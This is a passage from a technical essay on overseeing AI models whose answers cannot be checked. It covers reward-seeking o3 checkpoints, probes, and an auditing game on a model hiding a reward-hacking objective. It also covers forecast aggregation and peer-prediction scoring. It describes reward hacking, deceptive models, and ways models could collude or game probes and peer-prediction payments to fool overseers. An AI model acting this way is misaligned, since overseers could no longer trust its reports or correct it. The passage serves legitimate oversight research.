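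*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides direct evidence on what training selects for. It describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

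To separate the two, the researchers further trained models on artificial documents in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measured how often the models sided with the grader, users or developers. They tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points during training. According to Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), this training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and later versions sided with the grader more often.

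This suggests that training of this kind drifts towards the policy that developers don't want. However, the experiment concerned a conflict over what to do, not a hidden fact that the grader could not check. It also followed a single training run, and safety training might have changed the result.

### Telling the model how good its grader is

If a model learns to satisfy its grader, developers might try to change which grader it aims to satisfy. Harris and colleagues propose adding a description of the grader to every training example. After training, developers give the model a description of a better grader than any used in training. They hope the model has learned how answers should depend on the grader and can work out what an ideal grader would want.

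They tested this first on political bias. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts and generated responses in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model, on these responses. One version of the training labeled each prompt with the style of its response, another shuffled the labels, and a third had no labels. On 1,350 new pairs, they asked for an unbiased response and had another AI model judge whether it treated both political sides equally.

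The second test concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing with the user. The value of s represented how suggestible the grader was and varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. At the end, the label described a grader who was not suggestible at all.

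| Condition | Even-handed political responses | Agreement with wrong sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both tests, but they undid less than half of the damage that the slanted responses had done to even-handedness. On sums, the model learned to respond strongly to the label in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

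The second test is also easier than the vault problem because of its reward. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more than agreeing, so the model was often rewarded for the truth in cases where a more suggestible grader would have rewarded a mistake. With correct labels, the model only had to extend a pattern it had already seen. Without labels, when values of s were spread evenly, always agreeing and always telling the truth earned the same on average, and the model agreed with wrong sums about as often as it had before training.

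A description of an ideal grader also works only as well as the model understands it. If the model interprets "ideal grader" as a very careful human, it will report what that human would conclude, which may be wrong if the picture in front of the camera is convincing enough.

### Reading the model's internal state

Both theorems concern training that relies only on a model's answers. An overseer may learn more by also examining the network's internal activity. A model that represents the thief and a model that represents an undisturbed diamond may give the same answer, but their internal activity probably differs. Adding that activity to what the overseer sees may therefore make two previously identical rows of the kernel different.

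A common tool for this is a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. In 2024, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" was in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on prompts without "Bob" and applied them where the models answered wrongly, scoring each probe on how well it ranked true statements above false ones. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in this score between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The models' internal activity therefore still indicated the right answer in most cases where their output was wrong.

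Newer tools aim to answer a wider range of questions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and explain it in words. Researchers have also built harder tests. In a 2025 auditing exercise, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the reward models used in RLHF and to hide this. Three of the teams, all with access to the model's internals and training data, discovered this hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replica of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it.

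These tools have the same problem. A network may represent both what is true and what people would believe, and a probe needs labelled examples to find the right one. If the overseer labels only statements that people judge correctly, a probe for human belief fits the labels as well as a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Some probes that worked well on ordinary statements failed on the same kinds of statements containing the word "not", so those probes had not found a general representation of truth.

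To tell the two kinds of probe apart, the overseer needs cases in which people would be fooled but somebody knows the truth. Researchers can create such cases by training a model to give wrong answers, hiding bugs in code or staging a theft from the vault. Mallen and colleagues could measure how well their probes worked because they had planted the errors themselves. If a probe is right in all 30 of 30 independent cases, its error rate on similar cases could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). If it is right in all 300 of 300, the upper limit on its error rate falls to about 1%.

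The calculation applies only to cases like those in the test. A model trained to give wrong answers about arithmetic may represent the truth more clearly than one that has learned over a long training run to say what its graders want to hear. Using the probe as a training reward would create another difference, because the model could improve its score by changing its internal activity without becoming more honest. An overseer who wants to rely on a probe therefore has reason to keep it out of training and to continue testing it on new cases where the truth is known.

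## Two forecasts when it is unknown which source knows more

An overseer who cannot check a model's answer may be able to ask a second model. If the two answers differ, the overseer has to combine them, and the right way to do so depends on what information each model has. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) opens with three reputable services' forecasts for a weekend in Tel Aviv, which put the chance of rain at 60%, 77% and 90%.

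Their *aggregator* has to combine such forecasts into one without any record of the forecasters' past performance. The forecasters are honest, share a prior and apply Bayes' rule to what they have seen. In the simplest version there are two of them, and one has seen everything the other has and more. The other's forecast is then redundant, and the aggregator should adopt the better-informed forecast unchanged, but does not know which of the two it is.

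### The price of not knowing which is better

Let x be the probability that the better-informed forecaster gives to an event, and let f be the aggregator's. On average, the aggregator's squared error exceeds the better-informed forecaster's by E[(f − x)²]. The *regret* of a rule for combining forecasts is the largest value of this excess over all pairs of sources in which one is better informed than the other. The rule that ignores both forecasts and always gives 1/2 has a regret of 1/4.

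Averaging the two forecasts has a regret of 0.0625. The worst case is an event with a prior of 1/2 where one forecaster knows only the prior and the other knows the outcome. The first forecasts 1/2 and the second forecasts 0 or 1, so the average is always 1/4 away from the truth.

Following the more extreme forecast would avoid this mistake, but its regret is even higher, at least 0.0714. Suppose the less-informed forecaster says 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. When that forecaster says 0.2, the better-informed one says 0 with probability 5/7 and 0.7 with probability 2/7. When it says 0.8, the better-informed one says 1 or 0.3 with the same probabilities. The rule therefore adopts 0.2 instead of 0.7, or 0.8 instead of 0.3, in two cases out of seven, which gives a regret of 2/7 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0714.

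The best rule gives the more extreme forecast more weight, but not all of it. It uses the *precision* of a forecast, φ(x) = 1/(x(1 − x)), which is high for forecasts near 0 or 1. For forecasts x₁ and x₂, the rule is

f = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂),

where each weight w is φ(x) if the forecasts are at most 0.4 apart and √φ(x) if they are further apart. If either forecast is 0 or 1, the rule adopts it. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 get weights in the ratio 3 to 7 and combine to 0.84, while 0.3 and 0.9 combine to about 0.66. The rule's regret is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, which is the lowest possible.

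The table gives each rule's average loss in the two examples above and in the faulty-channel example, where the overseer's impression of some code is a noisy copy of the model's.

| Rule | One knows everything, the other nothing | 0.2 or 0.8, with a better-informed second forecast | Faulty channel (70% and 90% signals) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.0625 |
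| More extreme forecast | 0 | 0.0714 | 0 | At least 0.0714 |
| Precision rule | 0 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.0225 |

In the faulty-channel example, the model's forecast is always the more extreme one, so following it loses no accuracy. The precision rule is slightly less accurate there but protects against worse cases.

To prove that no rule has a lower regret, Arieli and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses the two forecasters. The event has a prior of 1/2, and the less-informed forecaster says x or 1 − x equally often, with x below 1/2. After x, the better-informed forecaster says 0 with probability (1 − 2x)/(1 − x) and 1 − x with probability x/(1 − x), so its forecasts average to x. After 1 − x, it says 1 or x with the same probabilities, respectively. The adversary tosses a coin to decide which forecaster is better informed.

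With probability x/(1 − x), the aggregator sees the forecasts x and 1 − x. Each is equally likely to be the better one, so the aggregator's best answer is 1/2, which is 1/2 − x away from the right forecast. On average over the coin toss, every rule loses at least

x/(1 − x) × (1/2 − x)²,

so it must lose at least this much for one of the two results of the toss. The expression is largest when 4x² − 6x + 1 = 0, which gives x = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19. The aggregator then faces forecasts of 19% and 81% about 24% of the time, for a loss of 0.236 × 0.309² = 0.0225. Even an aggregator who knows everything about the two sources except how the coin landed cannot avoid this loss. For the other half of the proof, a numerical search confirmed that the precision rule never loses more.

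A record of earlier forecasts can remove the loss, even if nobody learned the outcomes. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, point out that an aggregator who knows how often each forecaster gives each forecast can tell which forecaster is better informed, because the better-informed one's probabilities are more spread out. In the adversary's example, only the better-informed forecaster forecasts 0 or 1. But the method depends on both forecasters interpreting their evidence correctly. A model that treats a 70% reliable signal as 95% reliable would give forecasts of 5% and 95%, and the aggregator would wrongly prefer it to a model with a 90% reliable signal.

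### When each source knows something the other does not

The precision rule's guarantee depends on one forecaster knowing everything the other knows. Suppose each forecaster sees one of the two settings from the earlier example. The two settings together determine whether a program is unsafe, but either one alone reveals nothing about this. Each forecaster honestly gives a probability of 1/2, so the aggregator always receives the same two forecasts and can do no better than answer 1/2 itself. Its regret is 1/4, no lower than if it had ignored both forecasters.

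The forecasts in this example leave out what the forecasters saw, but Arieli and colleagues show that the regret stays arbitrarily close to 1/4 even when the forecasts contain the answer. They adjust the example so that each forecast is slightly above or slightly below 1/2. In one version, the event happens exactly when both forecasts are on the same side of 1/2, and in the other, exactly when they are on opposite sides. Someone who knows which version applies can tell from the forecasts whether the event happens, but someone who considers both versions equally likely learns almost nothing from them, because that person doesn't know the information structure.

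Combining forecasts seems easier if the forecasters' signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the state is fixed, one signal tells you nothing about the other. Bayes' rule then needs only the forecasts and the prior. If odds are p/(1 − p), n forecasts combine as

combined odds = product of the forecasters' odds / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by the prior odds is necessary because every forecast already includes the prior, which should count only once. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prior is 80%, or odds of 4, and two forecasters both say 8/9, or odds of 8. The combined odds are 8 × 8/4 = 16, a probability of 94%. If the prior were 95%, the same two forecasts would combine to only 77%, because each forecaster would have seen evidence against the event. The product rule that Zhang and colleagues used to pool language models' answers assumes all answers are equally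 likely beforehand, so it would give 98.5% in both cases.

With two such forecasters, the damage from not knowing the prior is limited. Suppose the prior is either 19% or 81%, and both forecasters say 50%. If the prior is 19%, each has seen evidence for the event, and the correct combined forecast is 81%. If the prior is 81%, each has seen evidence against the event, and the correct combined forecast is 19%. The adversary can use this ambiguity to impose the same minimum regret of 0.0225 as before. Arieli and colleagues get a regret of 0.0260 by using the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior. Chen and colleagues get within 0.0001 of the minimum by multiplying the two odds and raising the result to the power 0.5168. This cautious rule turns two forecasts of 8/9 (88.9%) into only 89.6%.

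More forecasters can make the problem much worse. Suppose three-quarters of a large crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. This happens if the prior is 50%, each forecaster's signal is right three-quarters of the time, and the event occurs. It also happens if the prior is 70%, the event does not occur, and three-quarters of the forecasters receive a misleading signal. With the 70% prior, about 96% of the crowd would have said 75% if the event had occurred, so someone who knew the prior could work out whether it did. If the 50% prior has a probability of 3/8 and the 70% prior has a probability of 5/8, someone who doesn't know which prior is correct should say 1/2, and asking more forecasters would not help.

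By linking many such situations together, Arieli and colleagues prove that with n independent forecasters of equal quality, the regret of any rule is at least

1/4 − 3√(log n / n).

This bound is positive only for crowds of about 1,000 or more, but it reaches 0.16 for 10,000 forecasters and 0.24 for a million. In the worst case, somebody who knows the prior becomes almost certain of the answer as the crowd grows, while somebody who doesn't can do little better than forecast 1/2. An aggregator who copies any one forecaster does as well as that forecaster, so the regret measures only the failure to benefit from the other forecasters.

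The only missing number is the prior, which a record of past forecasts can again supply. A calibrated forecaster's average forecast equals the prior, so over many similar questions the forecasts would average 50% in the first situation and 70% in the second. This doesn't help with the two settings, where both forecasters always say 1/2.

### Specialised sources and better questions

An overseer who sees the signals themselves, but does not know how they are correlated, can follow the cautious policy of de Oliveira and colleagues. With two states and two actions, that policy uses only the best source, but with more actions it can be better to use different sources for different decisions. Suppose the doctors in their Covid example also have a flu treatment. If they base both treatments on the same symptom, they can guarantee a payoff of 15 per patient. If they use the cough to decide on the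 Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment, they can guarantee 17. With two states, the cautious policy always needs fewer sources than there are actions.

*Complementary Information Sources* considers a decision-maker who can consult only one source but can choose it after learning what the decision is. An overseer who can choose between the model's signal and the alarm in the earlier code example is better off than one who always has the same source, because each is worth more for some decisions. Wang proves that such a choice is at least as good as a third source in every decision exactly when the third source is a garbling of a lottery that picks one of the available sources at random and reveals which one it picked. With specialised sources like these, the overseer needs to know which decisions each source is good for, and there may be no source that is more informative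 overall.

The aggregator can also learn how the forecasters' information overlaps by asking them to predict one another's reports. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the aggregator wants the sum of several independent numbers, each zero on average. Suppose the numbers are 1, −2 and 3. The first forecaster sees the 1 and the 3 and reports 4, and the second sees the −2 and the 3 and reports 1. The aggregator can't tell from these reports how much information they share. If asked to predict the second report, the first forecaster says 3, because they expect the number they can't see to be zero. The aggregator now knows that both reports include the 3, so it adds the reports to get 5 and subtracts 3 to get the correct sum, 2.

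When many forecasters share one number in this way, no formula that uses only their original reports can guarantee a lasting improvement over ignoring those reports. In the paper's general model, each independent number is visible to some group of forecasters, and one well-chosen question per forecaster is enough to recover the sum. If there are n forecasters and the aggregator can ask only d questions, the best guarantee leaves a fraction 1 − d/n of the avoidable error. The forecasters must know how the information is distributed among them, and the payments that keep them honest ultimately depend on the true value of the sum.

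### Testing forecasters against outcomes

An overseer who learns the outcome of each forecast can test both forecasters for *calibration*, but this may not show which one knows more. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. Someone who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, but someone who knows very little can be too. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated.

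In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who doesn't even know how often it rains can almost certainly pass the calibration test, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. The forecasts must be random because any fixed rule fails if it happens to rain on exactly the days when the rule gives a chance of rain below 50%. The weather cannot depend in this way on a random draw.

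Sandroni extended this result to a much wider class of tests in 2003. Feinberg and Stewart explain in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) that later work extended it to all tests that follow a single forecaster step by step and that a fully informed forecaster is sure to pass. The argument uses a minimax theorem from game theory. Whatever process generates the outcomes, forecasting its true probabilities passes the test. The theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy passes for all processes.

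A tester can get around the result by demanding a forecast of the whole future on the first day, or by considering only some kinds of process. In 2009, Stewart showed that a tester with prior beliefs about the process can usually tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones, if the tester accepts that an informed one will occasionally fail. Replacing the test with a payment does not automatically help. According to *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), if expertise means knowing which model of the world is correct, there is no contract tied to outcomes that every informed forecaster would accept and uninformed ones would reject.

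### Testing two forecasters against each other

Testing a forecaster is much easier when there is a second one to compare it with. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) take each forecaster separately, multiply the probabilities it gave to what happened, and choose the forecaster with the larger product.

A forecaster who knows less is unlikely to win this test by a wide margin. Suppose A knows the true probabilities and B does not. If A gives the next event a probability of p and B gives it q, the ratio of B's product to A's changes by a factor of q/p with probability p, and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The average factor is q + (1 − q) = 1. The expected ratio therefore stays at 1 however B chooses the forecasts, so the probability that B finishes ahead by 20 to 1 or more is at most 1/20.

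B can avoid falling behind only by giving forecasts close to A's. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that, for any desired reliability, there is a fixed number of periods such that either the test picks A, or B's forecasts were close to the truth in all but that many periods. The test can be quick. With the 90% and 70% signals, the ratio in the model's favour typically grows by a third with each piece of code whose quality becomes known, and reaches about 300 to 1 after 20 pieces.

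*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) shows that a version of this test is essentially the only one that meets three reasonable requirements. The test must treat the forecasters alike. Neither forecaster's own forecasts may imply that the other will probably win decisively. And if something happens that one forecaster considered much more likely than the other did, the one who considered it more likely must have some chance of coming out ahead. The winner may still know nothing. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, the test ranks someone who always says 60% above someone who always says 10%, although both are wrong.

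Feinberg and Stewart propose a different test, *cross-calibration*, which checks the outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, take all the periods in which one forecaster gave unemployment a 40% chance of rising and another gave it 30%. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one of the two fails. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If there is such a forecaster, an ignorant one fails, except on a set of true processes that is small in a topological sense. If all the forecasters are ignorant, a stricter version of the test still stops two of them from passing together, with similarly rare exceptions, provided they can't coordinate their random choices. However, the stricter version also fails some informed forecasters.

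An overseer can also use cross-calibration to check whether one source knows everything the other knows. With the faulty channel, the model's 90% forecasts are right equally often whether or not the overseer's impression agrees. With independent errors, they are right only 79.4% of the time when the two conflict. The model would then pass an ordinary calibration test but fail cross-calibration, and the overseer would learn that its own impression adds information. The overseer would need about 60 conflicts, or 170 pieces of code in all, for the gap between 90% and 79.4% to be roughly twice the usual chance variation.

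### Questions whose answers never come

All of these tests require known outcomes, so an overseer cannot run them on questions whose answers nobody ever learns. The overseer can test the forecasters on other questions and assume that the one that does better also knows more about the unanswered ones. This assumption is safest when the answers are hard but possible to find, because the overseer can then choose some of the questions at random and investigate them thoroughly. If the forecasters can't tell in advance which questions the overseer will choose, their results on those questions are a fair guide to the rest.

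The overseer has no such sample for questions that no investigation can settle. A model may have the better record at predicting whether code passes its tests and still know less about faults that no test would reveal. The overseer can measure the spread of a forecaster's past probabilities without knowing the outcomes, but the spread indicates knowledge only if the forecaster is calibrated, which the overseer cannot check on these questions either.

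The precision rule also works without outcomes. But its regret guarantee of 0.0225 holds only if one forecaster knows everything the other knows, and an overseer who sees only the forecasts may be unable to confirm this. If each forecaster might hold half of the answer, no rule for combining their forecasts can guarantee a regret below 1/4.

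## Checking answers against one another when none can be verified

The rules for combining forecasts assume that forecasters are honest. When nobody will learn the right answer, an overseer cannot reward honesty by comparing reports with outcomes, and a score based on the overseer's impression rewards a model for predicting that impression. In *peer prediction*, the overseer asks two sources the same question and rewards each according to how well its report predicts the other's, which doesn't require knowing the answer.

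### Paying for a prediction instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed the method for ratings such as product reviews. In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 85% if the quality is high and 45% if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience thinks less of the product, but still believes there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If a website paid buyers when their ratings matched, this buyer would report a good experience.

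The website can instead use each buyer's report to forecast another buyer's report. It forecasts a 71% chance that the other report will be good if the first is good, and a 54% chance if the first is bad. It then pays the first buyer the natural logarithm of the probability it had forecast for what the other buyer reported, plus a constant to keep payments positive. If the other buyer is honest, a buyer with a bad experience expects −0.69, before the constant is added, from reporting it and −0.75 from reporting a good one. The honest report earns more because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected payment is highest when the forecast matches the buyer's own beliefs, and an honest report produces that forecast.

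No buyer gains by being the only one to lie, but buyers can gain by lying together. If they all report good experiences whatever happens, each receives ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when they are all honest. To make its forecasts, the website also has to know the prior and how often each kind of product satisfies buyers.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004, works without those numbers. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the votes to its average predicted share, and respondents earn a separate score for predicting accurately. Answering honestly is an equilibrium if the crowd is very large, its members share a prior, and their evidence is independent once the truth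 is fixed.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same idea to choose an answer. Most people wrongly say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% say "yes", and 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know these two percentages but not which one applies, so they predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is lower than they predict, so the method chooses "no", the *surprisingly popular* answer.

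If the two worlds seemed equally likely at first, people who vote "yes" predict 78% and people who vote "no" predict 66%, for an average of 73%. The truth serum also gives each voter a reason to be honest. Someone whose evidence favours "yes" expects to score 0.02 by voting "yes" and −0.33 by voting "no". Someone whose evidence favours "no" expects to score 0.17 by voting "no" and −0.12 by voting "yes".

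These predictions supply the information missing from the earlier example of a large crowd, where three-quarters of the forecasters said 75% and the rest said 25%. If the prior is 50% and the event occurs, the crowd predicts on average that 56% will give the higher forecast. If the prior is 70% and the event does not occur, the average prediction is 88%. The actual share is 75% in both cases, so the higher forecast is surprisingly popular only when the event occurs.

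Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority's, and 48% less often on state capitals alone. The method depends on some respondents having good evidence, and a crowd with misleading evidence will still get the answer wrong. The method may also help less with language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found it no better than an ordinary majority vote among models, and attributes this to models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people.

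### Why a garbled report earns less

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, show that payments like these depend on a property of garbling. They propose paying each source a measure of the dependence between its reports and another source's. One such measure is Shannon's *mutual information*,

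I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

which is zero when X and Y are independent and grows as each becomes a better guide to the other. The overseer can estimate it from the two sources' reports on many similar questions.

Let X be a source's signal, R its report and Y the other source's report. The source produces R from X without seeing Y, so once X is known, R provides no further information about Y, and I(R; Y | X) = 0. The information that X and R together provide about Y can be split up in two ways:

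I(X; Y) + I(R; Y | X) = I(R; Y) + I(X; Y | R).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Lying, adding noise and leaving things out all garble the signal, so none of them can raise the payment, whatever the other source does. The inequality is the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem again, with the other source's report in place of the state.

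Suppose two models each judge code correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and half of the code is good. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If one of them flips a random quarter of its reports, agreement falls to

0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 66%,

and mutual information falls from 0.32 bits to 0.08.

Rewarding agreement would also discourage flipping here, but only because good and bad code are equally common. If 95% of the code were good, a model that always reported "good" would agree with an honest model 86% of the time, more often than a second honest model would. Its constant report would have no mutual information with anything.

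### What the payment cannot detect

The payment measures how closely the reports are related to each other, not to the truth. The table shows the same two models using different strategies. Both can predict exactly what a human reviewer will say about the code, and the reviewer is right 70% of the time.

| What the models report | Agreement | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
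| Both report their own findings | 82% | 0.32 | 90% |
| One flips a quarter of its reports | 66% | 0.08 | 90% and 70% |
| Both report the opposite of their findings | 82% | 0.32 | 10% |
| Both report what the reviewer would say | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| Both say "good" if the file has an even number of characters | 100% | 1 | 50% |

If two models both swap the labels "good" and "bad", they earn as much as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment rule can always prevent this without using some information about the prior, because swapped reports look exactly like honest reports from a world where the signals' meanings are reversed. They consider such strategies unnatural and risky. An overseer who knows a few of the answers can also detect the swap.

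Counting characters requires the models to collude by settling on the same arbitrary rule. Reporting the reviewer's opinion needs less coordination, because training on human judgments already pushes both models towards it. Honesty is still an equilibrium in this example. If one model reports its own findings, the other agrees with it more often by doing the same (82%) than by copying the reviewer (66%, if the reviewer's errors are independent). But if both copy the reviewer, they hide what they know and each receives three times the reward it would get if both were honest.

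This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares a full signal with its garblings. Each model's full signal includes its own finding and its prediction of the reviewer's verdict, and reporting both would earn at least as much as reporting either. A one-word answer can report only one of them. Either choice is a garbling of the full signal, and the theorem does not rank two garblings of the same signal.

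An overseer who has the reviewer's verdict can remove the incentive to copy it by rewarding the models only for the mutual information between their reports that remains once the verdict is known. Copying the reviewer then scores zero, while two honest models score 0.26 bits each if all the errors are independent. But both models might instead report what a more careful reviewer would say, and the overseer cannot correct for this without that reviewer's verdict.

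### Small models that score larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models that write long answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The score for the answer it read is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

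If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers. The expert never has to decide whether an answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge restored less, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

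They also tested whether scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. They think this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer on its own, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

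The advantage disappears when the expert is larger. The next table shows how the scores correlated with correctness for answering models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
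| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best judge did better than the best expert, so these results support using peer prediction only when no strong, trustworthy judge is available. The explanation about reliance accounts for scores that become less useful as experts grow, but not for scores that are higher for wrong answers. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics, almost zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

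Qiu and colleagues tested the majority problem with groups of four models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The paper's theorems cover only a model that deceives on its own, and collusion remains an open problem.

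### Consistency within one model

An overseer with only one model can still compare its answers to different questions. *Contrast-consistent search*, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), was an early method of this kind. It appends "Yes" and "No" to each question and records the model's internal activity for both versions. It then trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

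(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

This penalty is zero when one version has probability 1 and the other has probability 0. The method uses no labels, but it cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, because swapping every answer leaves the penalty at zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any feature a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a city, can satisfy the same condition. A probe can give "Yes" a probability of 1 for questions that mention a city and 0 for all others, and do the reverse for "No". This probe has zero penalty, although it ignores whether the answers are true. In experiments, the method found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity, which could be the opinion of a character in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised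 methods to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what a simulated character knows.

A later method has had much better results. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds coherent. The score of a set is

α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

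where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is a form of peer prediction in which the other labels take the place of a second source. Giving every example the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so the method also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It accepts changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape from poor starting points.

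Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct answers for judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. For judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless, it did better than fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels. Models outperform people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. On that task, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while people reached 60%. In a larger test, the researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

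The most coherent labels were mostly true even on questions about common misconceptions, which is some evidence that coherent labels don't simply follow human opinion. But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those containing the word "sun", it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically, showing that this kind of training works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data.

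*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents harder tests for methods of this type. It replaces the coherence search with a procedure that needs less computation and that earlier work had found similarly accurate, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. In one test, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of accuracy. A second used training sets in which nearly all the code was safe, and a third mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of the three, and combining several methods helped only partly. These conditions are likely in oversight, where malicious code is rare and a model may represent human opinion more prominently than the truth.

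### When models make the same mistakes

Checking one model against another is most useful when they fail on different questions, but language models often fail on the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after adjusting for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, with more overlap among models that share a developer or base architecture.

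Different models' errors can overlap heavily. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. On Colombian law questions, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. The surprisingly popular rule could recover some of the correct answers that the majority vote missed, but only if the models that were right also predicted that the others would be wrong.

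If every pair among n judges has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts gives about as much information as

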